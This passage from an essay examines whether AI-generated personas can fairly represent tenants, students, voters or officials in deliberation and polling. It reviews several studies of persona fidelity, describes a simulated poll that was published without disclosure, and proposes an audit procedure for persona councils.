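The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. Engineers can measure whether one route is ten minutes quicker than another, but whether tenants should endure two years of building work to save commuters those ten minutes is a moral question. Many philosophers think that moral questions have right answers, and if so, the theorem could apply to them in principle. But we can't tell whether a majority vote helps or hurts without knowing whether the voters are right more than half the time, and disputed moral questions have no agreed answers to check them against.

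A council built for accuracy would look quite different from one built for representation. It would include tenants only if they knew something others didn't, such as which street floods in November. A tenant persona lacks that knowledge because it has no experience of living there.

### Rountree and Gastil's simulations

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) defend using simulated discussion to help people deliberate, but they want those people to make the decisions themselves. They argue that giving a model the power to decide policy would undermine citizens' voices and traditional political representation.

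Rountree and Gastil's demonstration uses GPT-4o to write personas and have them discuss pupils' mental health in American schools. When asked what values are at stake, a parent raises equity and a school counsellor raises access. A pupil objects that access to a counsellor is little use if the counsellor doesn't understand her culture, and a teacher asks who will see the records. That list would be a reasonable starting point for a school board. Rountree and Gastil concede that the conversation is tidier than any real one, and they leave open whether a model can simulate the harder task of reaching a good judgement.

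They describe two uses in detail. Trainee facilitators could interrupt a simulated discussion, see how it continues, and try again without taking up a real group's time. Officials could also consult faster in an emergency. For example, a health official facing a new virus might simulate the arguments over travel bans and quarantine within minutes, edit a short summary, and send it to affected communities for comment in the first 72 hours. In this second use, the personas' statements are a draft that real people can reject, which partly meets Saward's condition.

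It is easy to slip from using a simulation for help to letting it decide, though. The sample prompts in the article end by telling the model to have the personas rank the policy options and to print the ranked list. A hurried official could easily mistake that list for a poll. Rountree and Gastil also suggest that governments short of money could use simulations instead of advisory citizens' assemblies, which is hard to reconcile with their insistence that AI should not replace engagement with real people. A simulation may well improve the decision if the alternative is no consultation at all, but it still wouldn't be a consultation.

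### Missing perspectives in a student assembly

*The Empty Chair* tested the more modest use on people. Nineteen student volunteers, most of whom already cared about sustainability, spent three days as delegates to an assembly on how their university should meet its climate commitments. The assembly included no staff, lecturers or neighbours, and few people who would give sustainability a low priority. At an earlier assembly, students had tried to play such people themselves and struggled to be convincing.

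The experiment took one hour. In groups of four or five, the student delegates spent 30 minutes drafting questions for a panel of experts while the software transcribed their discussion. A facilitator then had the software generate biographies of absent stakeholders, and the group chose one to hear from. The software displayed what that persona disagreed with and thought the delegates had missed, and could propose a question for the experts. The delegates then discussed whether to take the persona's concern into account.

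In a survey afterwards, the delegates agreed most strongly that the activity had sparked discussion of missing perspectives, with an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7. They rated its usefulness at 5.61 and the proposed questions lowest, at 5.42, because many were too general or repeated what the group already had. The groups didn't put forward most of those questions, but two groups did ask about the cost of the university's policies to small businesses, clearly adapting the personas' questions. One delegate said it wasn't that Tony, an invented business owner, didn't care about climate change, but that "he can't afford to care about it in that regard". Another valued the facilities worker's perspective because such workers know better than the university's president where waste occurs.

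Some delegates were uneasy, and one feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices "by acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That delegate wanted it to list missing points without inventing people to make them. Other delegates liked the biographies because they made a concern feel like a real person's problem. Facilitators suggested presenting the exercise openly as role-play.

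*The Empty Chair* acknowledges that its evidence is limited. Delegates reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability (5.53, up from 4.84), but the first survey came before the assembly began, so hearing from other delegates may have contributed to the increase. No comparison group did ordinary role-play or received a list of overlooked issues. Nobody asked business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them. The experiment supports the claim that personas can get a like-minded group to consider something new, but it doesn't show whether they do so better than a good facilitator with a checklist.

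### Why arguments need no mandate

Without a test of the business personas' accuracy, a vote by Tony would have had no authority. The missing test matters much less for how the delegates used him. Once they had asked the experts what the policies would cost small businesses, the answer depended on the costs, not on whether Tony resembled a real shopkeeper. A vote has force only because of who cast it, but personas need no mandate to surface arguments, because people can check an argument for themselves and discard it if it fails.

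The prompt author still has some influence when personas only raise objections, because a group that has read three prepared objections may not look for a fourth. But the group can add its own objections, and a bad objection wastes only a few minutes. A persona's vote, however, can change a decision without persuading anyone.

A persona can also give invented testimony that looks like an argument. When the tenant persona says "I have already had to move twice because of building work", the statement is worthless as testimony because the persona has never moved. Delegates can still use it to form a question for the tenants, such as how many households on the route have moved because of building work.

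## Tying personas to the people they stand for

A tenant persona's history of moving house has to be made up if no tenant has told the prompt author anything. The author could instead base the persona on tenants' survey answers or recordings of what they said, or give every tenant an agent to instruct. The table lists these methods by how much control they give the people represented, from least to most. Disclosure and audit come last because they can be combined with any of the others.

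| Method | What the people control | Misplacement | Flattening | Author's choice of seats | Lack of authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas from answers or interviews | What they tell the researcher | Reduces it | Reduces it partly | No effect | No effect |
| Personas from recorded speech | Their own words, if the audience hears them | Largely untested | Reduces it partly | No effect | No effect |
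| Delegate agents | Instructions, corrections and withdrawal | Lets people correct it | Persists unless the agent asks about the topic | Gives a seat to whoever joins | Can supply authorisation |
| Disclosure and audit | Objections to the personas' statements | Helps detect it | Helps detect it | Exposes it | No effect |

### Interviews and survey answers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans, each based on a two-hour interview. An AI interviewer followed a script written by sociologists and asked about people's lives and their views on society. For every survey question, the program gave a language model the full transcript of one person's interview, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. The people and their simulations both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey,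 and the people answered them again two weeks later.

The paper's best-known figure, 85 per cent, measures the agents against those repeat answers. People gave the same answer as before 81.25 per cent of the time, while the agents matched people's first answers 68.85 per cent of the time:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The division is a fair way to judge the method, because no simulation can reliably match answers that people themselves change. But anyone running a council needs to know how often an agent gives the same answer as the person it represents, which was 69 per cent of the time on these questions. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 58 per cent before the division. Random guessing would score 27 per cent.

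The General Social Survey is well known, so a model's training data may describe its results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by running 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as people's willingness to share an article or their attitude to hiring algorithms. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions, over half of them from personality tests. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's earlier answers and then responded to the new studies as that person's digital twin. The researchers also tested it with less information about each person.

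| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to its person's, so it isn't comparable with the 69 per cent above. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when its person answered 5 scores 0.83. On this measure, adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, and the demographic facts themselves improved little on the default view.

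The correlation shows whether people who score high on an outcome have twins who also score high. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, which is an easier test. Nearly every tenant cares more about whether trams are safe than about what colour they are, so a persona that knows nothing about a particular tenant can still predict which questions she will rate higher, but it can't pick out the few tenants who do care about the colour. A council that gives several seats to tenants needs personas that reflect the differences between them, and a correlation of 0.2 is weak evidence that they do.

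The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no persona than to those of the people they copied. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

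Peng and colleagues found that using the twins to estimate a group's average opinion was about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. The twins' averages missed the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation.

#### A reply with better data

In a later revision of their paper, Park and colleagues checked for the same faults using Claude Opus 5.5. They confirmed that personas with only demographic information are closer to the default view than to the person. When the prompt included both the interview and the person's survey answers, the personas were closer to the person.

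| What the prompt contained | Same answer as the person (%) | Same answer as a model with no persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61 | 75 |
| Interview and survey answers | 73 | 64 |

The people themselves gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time after two weeks. The fuller prompts also reduced flattening, raising the spread of answers from 70 to 87 per cent of the human level. Across eight measures of distortion, they typically closed about half the gap between the demographic personas and people. No measure reached the human value, and one didn't improve at all. In games played for money, the agents' choices were still more calculating than people's, and none of the prompted versions predicted a person's choices better than the average choice did.

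The two studies differ in model, data and questions, so they don't show which difference matters most. The data probably matters a lot. Park and colleagues removed duplicate questions, but they estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Personality tests reveal much less about how someone will react to an unfamiliar situation. For a council on a tram line, this suggests interviewing tenants about trams. The interview might not need to be long, because removing 80 per cent of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

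*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* finds that increasingly detailed persona descriptions, such as the customer profiles that marketers use, made the personas less varied, so adding detail for its own sake may do harm.

#### Personas of Amazon reviewers

Personal data can also record what people did. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, maps the product preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. It then places personas on the same map, some built from a real reviewer's history and others written freely.

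The personas did well when judged one product at a time, with ranking accuracy between 72 and 85 per cent. Personas based on a real history also matched the overall human pattern of preferences far more closely than freely written ones did. But only 4.6 to 9.4 per cent of the real reviewers had a persona near them on the map. Personas within a group were also much more alike than comparable real reviewers, scoring 0.94 to 0.99 against 0.56 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of preferences.

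The experiment used two open models and was about shopping, so its figures won't carry over directly to politics, but the problem with the testing might. A prompt author who checks each tenant persona separately may find them all fairly accurate and not notice that the panel leaves out most of the tenants' minority views.

Even with better data, whoever writes the prompts still chooses the council's seats, and the people behind the data haven't necessarily authorised a persona to speak for them. Park's participants, who accepted $60 for an interview and some surveys, agreed to take part in research, not to have an agent vote on a tram line. The deliberation pilot's personas, built from clustered survey answers, rest on real opinions but also lack this authorisation.

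### Recordings of what people said

A persona is a paraphrase of a real person's views and may be wrong, whereas a recording at least lets the audience hear the person's own words. *Agora*, the MIT training tool (not the transit study of the same name), uses recordings to teach students how to find a policy that many people can accept.

An AI interviewer spoke with 90 people in the United States about their working lives, the minimum wage and whether firms should favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. A student drafts a policy, and GPT-4.1 reads every transcript and estimates how strongly each interviewee would support it, from 0 to 100. The student can click on an interviewee to play 60 to 90 seconds of interview clips that explain the predicted position, then revise the draft and see how the predictions change.

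Before the interviews, the 90 people had voted on two policies, and the model's predictions agreed with 82 per cent of these votes. That is encouraging, but the interviews covered the same two topics, so the transcripts may often have contained the answer. The check also didn't cover the students' own drafts. A $50 bonus for the drafts with the most predicted support gave the students a reason to look for wording that the model rated highly, whether or not the interviewees would like it.

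The clips could also mislead the student, because the model picks the passages that support its prediction. If it wrongly predicts that a shop worker opposes a draft, the student will hear the worker's real voice apparently explaining why. Nobody asks the worker whether the clips fairly represent her view of the draft.

*Agora*'s main experiment measured learning among 44 students. Some could hear recordings of the interviewees, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Students with the recordings reported understanding other people's perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints. This result supports using recordings to surface arguments, even if the predictions are wrong.

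#### Models trained on public meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used recordings to train personas of particular officials. They downloaded Zoom videos of an appeals court in Washington, DC, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Zoom highlights whoever is talking, so a program could read the name on the highlighted tile and attach it to the words. GPT-5 then wrote a profile of each speaker from their 25 longest speeches and labelled what each utterance did, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. The researchers trained three open models on the labelled transcripts and had them simulate whole meetings.

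Crowdworkers who saw a short real extract beside a simulated one identified the real one only 45.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Trained models were also more likely to bring a meeting to a vote.

Models can imitate officials in general more easily than one particular official. For the best model, a classifier accepted 61 per cent of the simulated turns as plausible for the intended speaker, but a classifier that had to pick that speaker from everyone at the meeting was right for only 33 per cent. Training had roughly doubled the second figure, so it reduced flattening but didn't eliminate it.

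None of these tests compares a simulated official's votes with the real official's. Merrill and Srivastava check whether a persona's vote fits what it said earlier in the simulation, and leave stronger tests of decisions to future work. A simulated school board could therefore look authentic, follow the agenda and reach a decision that the real board would reject.

The speakers have even less control here than the interviewees in *Agora*, because the method needs only a public video. The simulated school board uses members' real names, so a reader of an extract might think that a member said those words. According to the paper, such transcripts could spread misinformation or displace real participation. Recordings of public meetings also leave out everyone who doesn't speak at them.

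### Delegate agents

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) set a different standard for a persona of a real person. They define an agent as representing someone if the decision procedure produces an equivalent outcome with the agent as with the person, even if the agent doesn't sound like that person. They trained language models to stand in for people in groups seeking consensus, and concluded that the approach is feasible.

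This standard suits a council better than survey accuracy does, because it concerns the decision. But it is too easy to meet in a single vote. If a route wins by 90 votes to 10, an agent can vote against its tenant's wishes without changing the outcome, so a serious test would have to cover many decisions, including close ones. An agent that passed would still be unauthorised if the tenant had never agreed to it.

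*Habermolt*, a public website whose agents deliberate for absent users, asks for that agreement and lets users correct what their agents say. It works in six steps:

1. **Interview.** The agent asks its user about their views.
2. **Memory.** The agent keeps what seems worth recording in a free-text document, which it uses in every later deliberation.
3. **Opinion.** At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which its memory seems sufficient, and writes a short opinion. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.
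4. **Statements.** The agent can read everyone's opinions. If an important position is missing, it may write a candidate statement for the whole group to adopt.
5. **Ranking.** Every agent ranks the candidate statements, and the Schulze method selects the winner.
6. **Correction.** The user can edit or withdraw what the agent has written, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them a recent action that a model considers likely to misrepresent them.

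The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats each of the others wins, but majorities can also form a circle. Suppose that nine agents rank three statements:

| Agents | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. To break this cycle, the method also considers chains of wins, and a chain is as strong as its weakest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, more than C's direct win of 5 over A. B's only chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 5, less than A's direct win of 6 over B, so A wins.

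#### Opinions that users rarely correct

When *Habermolt* was written, the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is tentative, but it is consistent with the evidence that information about the question helps more than general information about the person.

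Users can correct a misplaced opinion, but few do. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, eight had ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, and others probably never looked, since a delegate is meant to save its user time. Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes in future, but opinions it has already submitted to other deliberations stay the same until the user finds and edits each one.

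The same problem weakens the users' authorisation. Someone who sends an agent to a deliberation about the tram has authorised it to speak on that subject, but someone who lets it choose which deliberations to join may be unaware of most of them. That is closer to signing a blank proxy form, and it would be a poor reason to tell her that she had a say.

#### What the designer still decides

With delegate agents, everyone who joins gets an agent, so nobody has to write a seat list and the prompt's author can't invent the electorate. But the volunteers may be quite unlike the town. If 30 homeowners and five tenants sign up, even perfect delegates will reproduce that imbalance. The organiser could recruit by lot, as for a citizens' assembly, but would then have to choose the quotas.

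The designer also chooses the model, the interview, what the memory keeps and how opinions become a result. *Habermolt* compares ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. The site's own method best represented the agents' views, but its statements were vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. One line of the designer's prompt can decide whether a group gets a general principle or a workable policy. When a single model read all the opinions, its statements scored between 1.4 and 1.8 on the same measure without an instruction to be specific, and between 2.9 and 3.9 with one.

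Two language models rated whether a method's statement fitted an agent's profile and opinion better than a plain summary did, and their ratings disagreed. One chose the "specific" statement in 26 per cent of the clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent. The comparison didn't include ratings from the users, who were best placed to say whether a statement represented them.

### The poll without respondents

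In March 2026, the US news site Axios reported a poll on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, commissioned by an organisation called Heartland Forward. A company called Aaru had put the questions to simulated people, not real Americans. According to 50+1, a site that collects opinion polls, the Axios report said that 88 per cent of Americans saw the problem as serious and fewer than half knew that the US rate was higher than in comparable countries.

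The release disclosed this at the bottom, but Axios's article originally left it out. Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that Axios later added a note that the article had been "updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm".

The missing disclosure can lead readers to misinterpret the results. Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) states that 67.7 per cent of rural "respondents" reported personal or second-hand experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth. A simulated person has no such experience, so the figure is at best an estimate of what rural people would report. It also reports that 51.1 per cent of Black respondents were extremely concerned, compared with 28.8 per cent of White respondents. Unless readers know that the respondents were simulated, they will take this difference as a fact about Black Americans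 and won't know to ask whether the model exaggerated it, as Pew's digital twins tended to do.

It is safer to put the disclosure in the same sentence as the result, because a note at the bottom of a document is easily lost when somebody quotes a number. For example, a city would report that four of six AI personas, written by its transport consultant, backed the route, rather than that "the residents' panel backed the route by four votes to two".

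The label should also give the simulation's purpose. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes three uses that differ in how much they require of the model: exploring ideas or question wording, replacing a human sample in a comparison, and predicting how a population will respond. Buyers can also consult Esomar's 2025 guidance on evaluating synthetic data, which *Answering the persona, not the person* mentions.

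### A proposed audit

Readers can learn from disclosure what the author did, but not whether another reasonable choice would have changed the decision. The procedure below is a proposed way to find out, not an established method. Its parts resemble tests that researchers have run separately, such as Pew's comparison of two models.

Before the first run, the author publishes the seat list, the full persona prompts, the question and its options, the voting rule, and the model with its settings. The author also keeps a record of every run, including those with seat lists that were later dropped. Then someone else repeats the council with one thing changed at a time:

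- **Nothing.** Running the identical council again shows how much the decision varies by chance.
- **The wording of the personas.** The new prompts keep the same facts but change their order, phrasing or emphasis. If the decision changes, it depended on how the author described people.
- **The groups.** The new seat list divides the town in another defensible way, for instance by age instead of by tenure. This tests the author's choice of seats.
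- **The model.** The seats and prompts stay the same. A different decision suggests that the model supplied much of what the personas appeared to think.
- **The personas themselves.** The same number of agents discuss the question with no assigned viewpoints. If they reach the same decision, the default view may be enough to explain it.

Someone other than the author should choose the alternative groupings, since the author could pick harmless ones. Opponents of the decision could propose some of them, because they have the strongest reason to look for one that matters.

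An audit of the tram council might produce these invented results:

| What changed | Runs | Runs that chose the original route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 19 |
| Wording | 20 | 17 |
| Groups | 20 | 8 |
| Model | 20 | 18 |
| No personas | 20 | 18 |

The city should report every row. A single total of 80 wins in 100 runs would make the route look well supported, even though it lost most of the runs with other groups. The route also won nearly every run without personas, so the original vote is poor evidence of what the residents' viewpoints contributed. Even if all of a row's 20 repetitions reach the same decision, the true rate at which the decision changes could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

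#### Review by members of the group

Although reruns can show that a decision is unstable, they can't show whether a tenant persona sounds like a tenant, because every version might misrepresent tenants in the same way. Real tenants therefore also read the persona's statements as part of the audit.

An open invitation to comment would probably bring few replies, judging by how rarely Habermolt's users revised their agents' opinions. Paying a small number of randomly chosen tenants would work better. Each tenant should give their own view of the routes before reading the persona's statements, because fluent statements may influence what they say. They then mark which statements they would make themselves and which they reject, and add anything missing. The city publishes the rejections beside the original statements.

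Even ten reviewers would help find missing arguments. If one tenant in five has an objection, the chance that none of the ten has it is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. Ten is too few to estimate how many tenants support a route, but the digital twins' averages in the study by Peng and colleagues were only about as good as asking ten people. So if the reviewers' own views conflict with the persona's vote, the city would do better to ask more tenants than to rewrite the persona.
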